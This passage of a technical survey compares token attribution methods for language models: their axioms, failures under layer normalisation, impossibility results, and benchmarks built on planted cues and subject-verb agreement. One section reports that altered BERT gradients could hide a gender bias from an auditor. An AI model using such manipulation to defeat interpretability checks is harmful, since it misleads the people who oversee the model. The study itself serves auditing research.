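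Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to produce the same scores. Gradients depend only on the function, so the plain gradient and IG both satisfy it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that SmoothGrad and SHAP do too. DeepLIFT and LRP violate it because they replace derivatives with ratios, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can reach different parameters for the same function depending on the random starting point, and that this should not change the scores.

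This axiom is open to dispute, because two networks can compute the same function by different processes, and someone who wants to understand the process may want their scores to differ. The axiom suits a user who only wants to know what the output depends on.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the target score for the text minus the target score for the baseline. The proof that exact IG satisfies it is short. Let

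*F*(α) = *f*(**b** + α(**x** − **b**))

be the target score at a fraction α of the way from the baseline **b** to the text **x**. By the chain rule,

*F*′(α) = Σᵢ (**x**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · ∇ᵢ*f*(**b** + α(**x** − **b**))

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into *F*(1) − *F*(0), which is *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**). On the right, the integral of the term for token *i* is by definition that token's IG score, so the scores add up to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**). The proof needs *f* to be continuous along the path and differentiable at almost every point on it.

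### What completeness leaves open

This proof doesn't require a straight path. The scores have the same sum along any path from the baseline to the text that is smooth or made of several straight pieces. But for the earlier function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros, which input ranks higher depends on the path.

| Path | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
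| Move *x*₁ first, then *x*₂ | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Move both together (IG) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Move *x*₂ first, then *x*₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of the two one-at-a-time paths (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to inputs that have equal values and can be swapped without changing the function. They acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy all their axioms. IG and the Shapley value rank the two inputs in the table in opposite orders, so the axioms cannot determine which input matters more. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to *x*₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

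Later work derives IG from other combinations of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats these derivations as support for IG, but points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Completeness alone is an even weaker guarantee. Dividing *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**) equally among all tokens would satisfy it, and so would swapping any two scores in a correct set. Checking the sum can show that IG used too few steps, but not whether the tokens are ranked in the wrong order.

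Because the proof holds for every baseline **b**, it can't validate the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model score near zero. For text they use zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They acknowledge that zeros are not a valid input to a text model. The text models they tested were a question classifier and a translation system, neither of them a transformer. In a model that rescales every embedding before using it, a short embedding doesn't necessarily mean an unimportant word.

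### Gradient × input as an estimate of blanking

Gradient × input has a different justification. Setting the embedding of token *i* to zero moves it by −**x**ᵢ, so the first-order approximation of the target score gives

*f*(text) − *f*(token *i* blanked) ≈ ∇ᵢ*f* · **x**ᵢ

The left side is the leave-one-out score and the right side is gradient × input. The approximation is good for small movements, but blanking moves the embedding by its whole length. The next term in the expansion shows what goes wrong:

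*f*(text) − *f*(token *i* blanked) = ∇ᵢ*f* · **x**ᵢ − ½ **x**ᵢᵀ**H**ᵢ**x**ᵢ + …

where **H**ᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of *f* for that token, which measures curvature. In the function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², the second derivative for *x*₂ is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9. Gradient × input gives 18, leave-one-out gives 9, and curvature accounts for the whole gap. For a given curvature, doubling the length of the embedding quadruples the correction.

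Saturation is harder to correct. Suppose a unit applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), to a value *z* = 6 that comes from one token. Blanking the token lowers the unit's output by about 0.50, from 0.998 to 0.5. Gradient × input estimates a drop of 0.015, and including the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.059. A second token that adds a steady 0.1 to the output would rank higher than the first, although blanking it lowers the output by only a fifth as much.

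### When layer normalisation makes the scores vanish

In some models, gradient × input must be zero for every token, no matter how important the token is. Layer normalisation, as Ferrando and colleagues define it, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Rescaling the vector rescales the mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the output stays the same.

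Suppose a model normalises each token's vector before using it in any other way. Rescaling the vector then leaves the target score unchanged:

*f*(*c***x**ᵢ) = *f*(**x**ᵢ) for all *c* > 0

with the other tokens fixed. The derivative of the left side with respect to *c*, at *c* = 1, is ∇ᵢ*f* · **x**ᵢ. The right side does not depend on *c*, so its derivative is zero. Therefore

∇ᵢ*f* · **x**ᵢ = 0

The gradient is at right angles to the embedding, and gradient × input is zero.

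Suppose a model divides the embedding (3, 4) by its length, 5, and outputs the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with the embedding is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The gradient norm is 0.16, which shows that the output depends on this token. But the norm also depends on the embedding's length, which doesn't affect the output. With the embedding (0.3, 0.4), the output is still 0.6, while the gradient norm is 1.6.

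IG with a baseline of zeros does no better. Every point on its path except the baseline is a rescaled copy of the text's embeddings, so the gradient at each of these points is at right angles to the embedding and every score is zero. Completeness would require the scores to sum to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**), which may be large, but its proof does not apply here because *f* is not continuous along the path. The normalised vector jumps at zero, where the standard deviation is also zero.

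One of the argument's two conditions is that the normalisation has no epsilon term, the small constant that implementations add to the variance to prevent division by zero. With an epsilon, the function is continuous and exact IG is complete again, but the entire change in output may occur very close to the baseline. If the variance of an embedding's coordinates is 0.0025 and epsilon is 10⁻¹², the output changes mainly while the embedding is around 1/50,000 of its full length. IG with 1,000 steps computes its first gradient at 1/1,000 and misses nearly all of the change. This error would be detectable because the scores would sum to nearly zero.

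The other condition is that no residual path carries the vector around the normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern language models normalise the input of each block, while the residual stream adds the block's output to the original, unnormalised vector. Lengthening an embedding then increases its weight relative to what the blocks add, so the target score can change and the argument fails.

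BERT is a more likely case. For each token, it adds a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, then normalises the sum before the first block. The argument therefore applies to the summed vector, apart from the effect of the epsilon in the normalisation. It does not apply to the vector after normalisation. It also does not apply to the word vector alone, because lengthening only that vector usually changes the direction of the sum.

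This may help to explain why gradient × input and IG have done poorly on BERT in some studies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports almost no correlation between IG and leave-one-out on two BERT sentiment classifiers. But this explanation is a conjecture that depends on which embedding the researchers attributed and which baseline they used, and interactions between tokens could also produce low correlations. A developer can check a particular model by computing the cosine between each gradient and its embedding. Unrelated vectors with 768 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so values thousands of times smaller would indicate that normalisation has cancelled the scores.

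### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the output would change if that feature moved a limited distance from its current value. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

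The problem appears even with one feature. Three models can all output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2, but behave differently near the input. Raising the feature there raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. Completeness forces the score to be 1 in all three models, because there is only one feature, so a user can't tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. No rule for interpreting the scores is therefore guaranteed to beat random guessing across all possible models.

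The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline extends outside that range. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the gradient measures exactly how the output responds to them, but the gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

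Two further results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that these failures are not limited to the worst case. For models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction to move a feature and which features the output was sensitive to. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

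None of the eight datasets contained text, and the theorem concerns how the output changes at points near the input, which users of token scores often aren't asking about. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a token were missing needs to compare the text with the baseline. If *f* were a sum of separate terms, one for each token, a complete and linear method would answer that question exactly. The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who reads a positive IG score as evidence that a stronger version of the word would raise the output further.

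Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task narrowly and testing it by running the model. They show that random sampling can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if there is a limit on how sharply its output can change as the features change. In their example, a model counts as sensitive if a 5 per cent change in the features alters the output by more than 1 per cent. With ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. By the formula in their theorem, five runs are enough for one feature, so the number of runs depends mainly on how many features the question involves. Many questions about text are even narrower. To find out whether replacing one name in a review with any of 50 others changes a classifier's label, a developer needs 50 more runs and no attribution method.

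*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different members of a group of correlated features, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across them. The paper works through tree-based and linear models, but a language model can also rely on any of several redundant cues. A ranking that is accurate for the model from one training run may therefore not hold for the model from the next.

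### Where LRP departs from leave-one-out

In a linear network, LRP scores equal leave-one-out scores. You et al. examined how far this equality fails in attention layers, starting with the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ for inputs 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP splits the credit for each multiplication equally, so the scores depend on which multiplication comes first.

| Method | *x*₁ = 2 | *x*₂ = 3 | *x*₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
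| AttnLRP, computing (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computing *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG from zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, input set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

To test whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax that shared their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. On images of digits, the AttnLRP scores from the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only about 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. IG gave identical scores for both networks, yet its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still estimate the effect of removal poorly. It is also unclear how much AttnLRP's sensitivity to multiplication order matters in practice, because the softmax in a standard transformer prevents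 this particular reordering.

The softmax causes two problems for AttnLRP. When all the attention scores are equal, the softmax produces equal attention weights, and AttnLRP can spread credit over tokens that had no influence. When the scores are large but similar, its local approximation can miss the large effect of removing one token. The version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP, avoids both problems because it sends no credit through the softmax. They compared the methods on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and longer IMDb reviews.

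| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout (combines attention weights across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On SST, bypassing the softmax only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than bypassing it in every layer, so most of the error arises in the later layers. On IMDb, the choice of layers hardly matters, and even the best correlation is low. Users could not rely on any of these methods for leave-one-out scores on long reviews.

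You et al. also used another possible standard, removing tokens cumulatively in order of their scores. By this standard, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant tokens at least as well as leave-one-out did. The gap was large on IMDb, but that comparison does not clearly favour either side, because they removed tokens in blocks of 16 and had computed leave-one-out for single tokens. Removing a token alone can have a very different effect from removing it after other tokens have gone. The study covers only one small transformer and a toy network, so it does not show how LRP behaves in large models that generate text.

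### Gradients that a developer can manipulate

A model's predictions do not determine its gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT classifiers so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant tokens. The altered models made the same predictions as the originals on 99 per cent of sentiment examples and 98 per cent of examples in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When tokens were scored by the absolute value of gradient × input, the first word had the highest score in 8 per cent of sentences in the original sentiment model and more than 99 per cent in the altered one. The altered model's percentage was almost as high under SmoothGrad.

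Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that they had trained to associate gender with medical professions. Gradient × input scored gendered pronouns 15 per cent above the average token before the alteration and 56 per cent below it afterwards. A model's developer could therefore hide the bias from an auditor who relied on these scores.

IG resisted the alterations best. In the sentiment test, the share of sentences in which it ranked the first word highest rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent, though a stronger alteration raised it to 48 per cent. Implementation invariance, to which Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance, can't fully explain it, because the plain gradient satisfies that axiom too. Averaging gradients along the path probably matters more. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000*x*) to a function of one variable changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.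 Completeness limits the resulting change in the IG score to 0.002. With many tokens, it limits only the change in the sum of the scores, so individual scores can still change by more.

The result matters even to developers studying their own models, who are unlikely to face deliberate manipulation, because it shows that an accurate model can have misleading gradients. Wang and colleagues advise using several analysis techniques that differ as much as possible. Developers must then decide what to do when the techniques disagree.

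### What disagreement and agreement prove

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said explanations disagreed when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none compared raw values, because different methods score features on different scales. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

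How much the methods disagree depends on the measure. Many studies use Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In one film-review sentence from *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the heat maps of several methods look alike and mostly highlight the word "technically", yet the average τ is only 0.01.

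Differences in the order of low-scoring tokens can lower Kendall's τ even when two methods agree on the most important token. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.88, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both rank the first token highest, but they reverse the order of the other three, so τ is 0. Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, is above 0.99. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation for this reason and reports higher agreement with it. Krishna and colleagues' measures include the share of top-ranked tokens that two methods have in common, which also ignores the order of the unimportant tokens and is closer to what a developer looking for one spurious cue needs.

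Better measures would not remove the disagreement between methods, and neither would dropping one method that consistently differs from the rest. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly across all its tasks and measures. Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as gradient norm and leave-one-out do, and then both can be right.

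Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct either, because methods that share a component can share its faults. In Wang and colleagues' altered models, gradient × input and SmoothGrad both ranked the first word as most important, and both were wrong. In a model that meets the layer-normalisation conditions, gradient × input and IG from zeros both assign zero importance to every token. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) object on similar grounds to validating a new method by its correlation with an established one. Such a correlation measures quality only if the established ranking is known to be right, which requires a model and a text for which the important tokens are known in advance.

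## Tests in which the important tokens are known

Researchers have often judged attribution methods by whether a few heat maps look sensible. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, criticize most work for either assuming a method is reliable or relying on this kind of inspection. As with the "3 out of 10" reviews, a map can look sensible without showing what the model relied on.

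A stricter test requires text in which the experimenter knows which tokens the model relied on. They can plant a cue in the training data and confirm that the model has learned it, or choose a rule of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and assume that the model follows it.

### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues began by inventing cue tokens that appear nowhere in the original data. They used these tokens, here called P (positive), N (negative) and C (context), in three ways.

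| Cue | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | P makes the text positive and N makes it negative |
| Token in context | The same, but only if C is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | P and N are both in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label |

The two-token cues imitate patterns such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself and the order matters.

A program then mixes the cue into real data. For each synthetic example, it draws a real text, inserts the cue tokens at random positions, and sets the label according to the cue, regardless of the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the two tokens into some of the real texts without changing the labels. A single cue token therefore didn't indicate the label, and the model was less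 likely to treat every text with an invented token as unusual.

They then trained two models of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the cue. Across three datasets and three cues, the lowest accuracy for models trained on the mixed data was 99.7 per cent with BERT and 99.8 per cent with an LSTM, an older architecture that processes a text one token at a time. The models trained on the original data all scored 50 per cent, as expected, because they had not been trained on the cue and nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary texts, learning the cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still do the original task.

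This is strong evidence that the planted token determines the output for single-token cues, but the evidence is weaker for two-token cues. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete cue, so a model that relied only on P or N would also score 100 per cent. The lone cue tokens in the training data encouraged the models to use both tokens, but the accuracy figures don't prove that they did. Removing C from the test texts would settle this, since a model that uses both tokens should then predict the sentiment of the review.

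### Precision and mean rank

With the important tokens known, Bastings and colleagues could score each method's ranking against them. If *k* is the number of tokens in the cue and *D* is the set of test texts, then

precision@*k* = (1/|*D*|) Σ (number of cue tokens among the top *k*) / *k*

mean rank = (1/|*D*|) Σ (position of the lowest-ranked cue token)

where both sums run over the texts in *D*. The best possible precision is 1. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single-token cue and 2 for a two-token cue.

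The two measures can favour different methods. Suppose one method ranks the two cue tokens 1st and 15th, and another ranks them 3rd and 4th. The first has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 15, while the second has a precision of 0 and a rank of 4. A developer who reads the top five tokens of each map would see both cue tokens only with the second method. In the experiment, for ordered pairs in toxic comments, the mean of the LSTM's gradients had slightly higher precision than their L2 norm (0.60 against 0.56) but a worse average rank (21 against 13).

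### Results on BERT and an LSTM

The datasets were SST2 (short film-review sentences), IMDb (longer film reviews), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the lowest and highest precision of each method over three single-token test sets and six two-token test sets. The IG scores are for logits and 100 steps, with a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

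| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| IG | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

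On BERT, the L2 norm reached a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine test sets. Its lowest, 0.87, was for the token in context in IMDb reviews. The L1 norm did equally well. The mean uses the same gradients but found fewer than half of the cue tokens, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel, as they did for token B in the toy model.

The methods ranked differently on the LSTM. Gradient × input found all the single-token cues, while the L2 norm found only about half of the tokens in two-token cues. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections may make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. The LSTM results also show that a method validated on an easy cue can do much worse on a harder one. In IMDb reviews, gradient × input had perfect precision for single tokens but only 0.35 for the token in context.

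Gradient × input had a mean rank of 212 in that last test, worse than the 161 for random scores, so it must have tended to put at least one of the two cue tokens near the bottom of its ranking. The sign of its scores may be one reason. C favours neither label by itself, and the second token in an ordered pair would produce the opposite label if it came first, so either could get a strongly negative score and come last. Gradient norm can't fail in this way because its scores are never negative. None of the configurations ranked gradient × input or IG by absolute value, so part of the gradient norm's lead on two-token cues may come from ignoring the sign. The sign is less likely to explain why gradient × input also did badly on the single-token cues on BERT, where the planted token fully supports the predicted label.

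These figures come from one training run each of two small models, with about 109 million and 5 million parameters. They are useful today mainly as evidence that the best method can change with the architecture and the cue. Bastings and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, recommending the L2 norm for finding simple token cues in BERT.

### The effect of IG's settings

On BERT, IG's precision depended heavily on the baseline and the target score. The figures below are the published results for 100 steps, averaged over the nine test sets.

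| Baseline | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mask token | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Padding token | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The averages combine very different results. With the padding token as the baseline and the logit as the target, IG had a precision of 0.79 for single tokens in SST2 and 0.14 for ordered pairs in the same sentences. The LSTM was less sensitive to the baseline. With the logit as the target, its average was 0.88 with zeros as the baseline and 0.84 with the unknown-word token.

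Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 took ten times as much computation and usually changed the results little. The clearest gain was on BERT with the mask baseline and the probability as the target, where precision for the token in context rose from 0.37 to 0.48 in SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 in IMDb reviews. Both 1,000-step results were still well below the precision reached in 100 steps with the logit as the target.

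With a baseline of zeros, IG and gradient × input had the same precision on all nine BERT test sets, to two decimal places. It made no difference whether IG used 100 or 1,000 steps, or the logit or the probability. Bastings and colleagues report this match without explaining it, but layer normalisation could produce it. If BERT normalises away the length of every embedding, then for any point α**x** on the path from zeros,

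*f*(α**x**) = *f*(**x**), so ∇*f*(α**x**) = ∇*f*(**x**)/α

The gradient has the same direction at every step, so IG's scores are gradient × input multiplied by a constant, and the ranking is the same. The probability is also constant along the path, so attributing the probability instead of the logit changes nothing. By the earlier argument about layer normalisation, all of these scores would be close to zero, and their order would depend on tiny remainders. This explanation holds only if the scores were computed for the vector that BERT normalises. If it is correct, extra steps from a zero baseline are wasted on such a model.

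### A weak configuration in use

A poorly chosen configuration can make attribution in general look useless. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked for spurious cues by combining token scores with methods that find influential training examples. They reduced each gradient to its mean because earlier work had reported good results with it and, unlike a norm, it has a sign. Bastings and colleagues report that the token scores ranked a planted single-token cue in SST2 first only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, and they attribute this to the use of the mean.

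This difference probably explains only part of the gap between the results. In Bastings and colleagues' own test on SST2, the mean of BERT's gradients still found 41 per cent of single-token cues, so other differences between the experiments must also have mattered.

The same reduction did better on a naturally occurring cue. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 IMDb reviews that contained a numerical rating and first checked that their BERT classifier used the rating. Removing it changed 9 per cent of the predicted labels, and inverting it, for example from 1 to 9, changed 34 per cent. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64 per cent of reviews for the gradient and 78 per cent for IG, compared with 1.7 per cent for random scores. So a configuration that rarely ranks a cue first may still be useful to someone who reads the top five tokens.

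However, inverting the rating left the label unchanged in about two-thirds of the reviews, so the model was also responding to the rest of the text. Nobody knows whether the rating belongs in the top five for those reviews, so the 78 per cent figure doesn't measure how often IG was right.

### Agreement as a natural cue

Agreement tests can use an existing language model and ordinary sentences, whereas planted cues require training a model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that predicts "are" should have used the plural noun "keys", and the singular noun "cabinet" should have made "are" less likely.

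Ding and Koehn built four datasets of this kind, two about the number of a verb and two about the gender of a pronoun. When a model predicts the correct form, an attribution method passes if the highest-scoring noun that matches the form outranks every noun that doesn't. When the model predicts the wrong form, a distracting noun presumably caused the error, so the expected order is reversed. Ding and Koehn also replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict only the number or gender, so that the gradient wouldn't reflect other words' influence on, for instance, whether the next verb is "vote" or "sing".

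The tests covered an LSTM, a related recurrent network called a QRNN, and a transformer with 247 million parameters. For all methods, the gradients were multiplied by the embeddings. Random scores pass about half of the cases.

| Method | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 29–45% | 24–67% | 55–78% |
| IG, 100 steps | 59–89% | 70–80% | 73–85% |
| SmoothGrad, 30 samples | 78–98% | 50–79% | 84–99% |

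Gradient × input was below chance on all four datasets for the LSTM, but it found all the single-token cues in Bastings and colleagues' LSTM classifiers, so knowing the architecture is evidently not enough to predict how well a method will do. Ding and Koehn found that even the number of layers matters. When they trained a QRNN with one fewer layer to imitate the original, IG's pass rate on one dataset rose from 80 to 98 per cent. They found no clear pattern among the many smaller transformers they tried, so they advise testing the exact model of interest.

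The two studies also reach different conclusions about gradient norms. Ding and Koehn left them out of the main comparison after preliminary tests, in which the plain gradient norm passed 48 to 67 per cent of cases on the transformer. But their test puts unsigned scores at a disadvantage. A large gradient norm for "cabinet" may be accurate, because the word can strongly push the model towards "is", yet the method fails if that norm exceeds the one for "keys". Bastings and colleagues' test tends to favour unsigned scores, because it counts finding any important token as a success, whatever the sign of its effect. The agreement results are therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to know which words supported an answer, and the planted-cue results to one who is looking for any word that matters.

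Ding and Koehn also measured whether scores stay the same when they should. For example, they replaced "nun" and "son" in a sentence with "woman" and "boy", which leaves the genders and the next pronoun unchanged. On the transformer, SmoothGrad's scores before and after such changes correlated at 0.60 to 0.78, and IG's at 0.48 to 0.54. Plain gradient × input on the QRNN had a correlation of 0.57 on the gender sentences but passed only 24 per cent of cases, so a method can be fairly consistent and still rank the wrong noun first.

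### LRP on newer models

Arras and colleagues used the same idea to compare LRP with simpler methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They collected about 29,000 tokenised examples from natural text, used a parser to find the subject of each verb, and applied each method to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table gives the share of correctly predicted examples in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

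| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% | 89% |
| LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% | 61% |
| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The gradient norm matched AttnLRP on BERT base, which agrees with the planted-cue results. On the Llama models, it was barely better than random scores at identifying which noun the models used, so its BERT results were a poor guide to how well it would work there. AttnLRP was best on Llama, but ALTI-Logit beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences, since the architectures share most of their components. The comparison left out IG and SmoothGrad, so it doesn't show whether averaging gradients would have helped on Llama.

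A different measure could have reversed some of these conclusions. Arras and colleagues tried one based on the assumption that every token of the subject should have a positive score and all other tokens a zero or negative score. Random scores achieved 0.50 on it, while AttnLRP achieved 0.38 on Llama-3.2-1B. They concluded that the assumption was wrong, which is reasonable, because words outside the subject can also make the correct verb form more likely.

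Errors in the answer key also affect scores. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. It scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct token. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 when Arras and colleagues used the correct subjects.

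Even a perfect parser identifies only the word that a grammarian would use to choose the verb, and the model may use a different one. Ding and Koehn describe a sentence that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", after which a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. All three attribution methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. The methods may all have been wrong, or the model may have got the right answer from the wrong noun. Ding and Koehn's test accepts any noun with the right number, but Arras and colleagues' test would count this result as a failure. Agreement tests are therefore partly tests of plausibility. The advantage of a planted cue is that the experimenter can check whether the model uses it.

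### A planted message in a long prompt

Researchers can test chat models without training them, by planting the cue in the prompt. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long passage of unrelated text. The sentence gave the password to an invented place, and the prompt ended with a question about the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed each prompt token's score for the answer.

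They measured the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient × input | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| AT2, based on attention weights | 21.2% | 6.6% |
| ABO, Zhang and colleagues' own method | 41.8% | 18.8% |

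The two gradient methods did little better than equal scores in the longer prompt. They also did poorly on Mistral-7B and on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, where more than 98 per cent of the score went to irrelevant text in prompts of 10,000 tokens. AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method described earlier, did better but also lost most of its accuracy in long prompts.

The measure ignores rank, so these results don't show that a gradient ranking would fail to reveal the password. About 75 of the 4,000 tokens count as relevant. Suppose the password has a score of 18 and every other token has a score of 1. Anyone who reads only the top of the list will still find the password. But the thousands of small scores add up, so the relevant tokens have only (74 + 18)/(3,999 + 18), or 2.3 per cent, of the total, which is the same share as the gradient norm achieved.

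Part of ABO's lead may also come from the measure. ABO adds an adjustable amount to the attention each prompt token receives and searches for the amounts that make the answer most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The penalty is meant to produce a sparse map, which has an advantage on this measure if its few large scores fall on relevant tokens. Precision@*k* on the password and the words that introduce it would allow a fairer comparison.

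The answer key is also less certain than in Bastings and colleagues' protocol. A correct answer shows that the model used the hidden sentence, but the surrounding text may also have influenced the answer's logit, and some words of the system prompt may not have mattered. Substituting a different password would confirm that the answer changes with it, and replacing the surrounding text would show how much the target score depends on that text.

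### Clean cues and false alarms

Planted cues are easier to find than most real ones. P and N are new tokens that perfectly predict the label, whereas a real cue may be a common word that only slightly changes the probabilities. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' IMDb classifier, the strongest manipulation of the ratings changed 38 per cent of the labels. A method that misses a perfect cue is unlikely to be reliable for weaker ones of the same kind, so the protocol is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. BERT and the LSTM gave different results, so even this inference applies only to similar models and cues.

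High precision also does not measure false alarms. A method that gave high scores to any rare token would always find P and N, whether or not the model used them. Bastings and colleagues could have tested for this by inserting the cue tokens into texts for the comparison models, which had never learned the cue, and checking where the tokens ranked. They report the accuracy of those models but not their token rankings.

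Evidence from image classifiers suggests that this risk is real. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and compared several kinds of explanation. Feature attribution sometimes indicated that a model depended on a cue when it did not. The explanations were also ineffective when the user didn't already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

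### Finding a cue without knowing it

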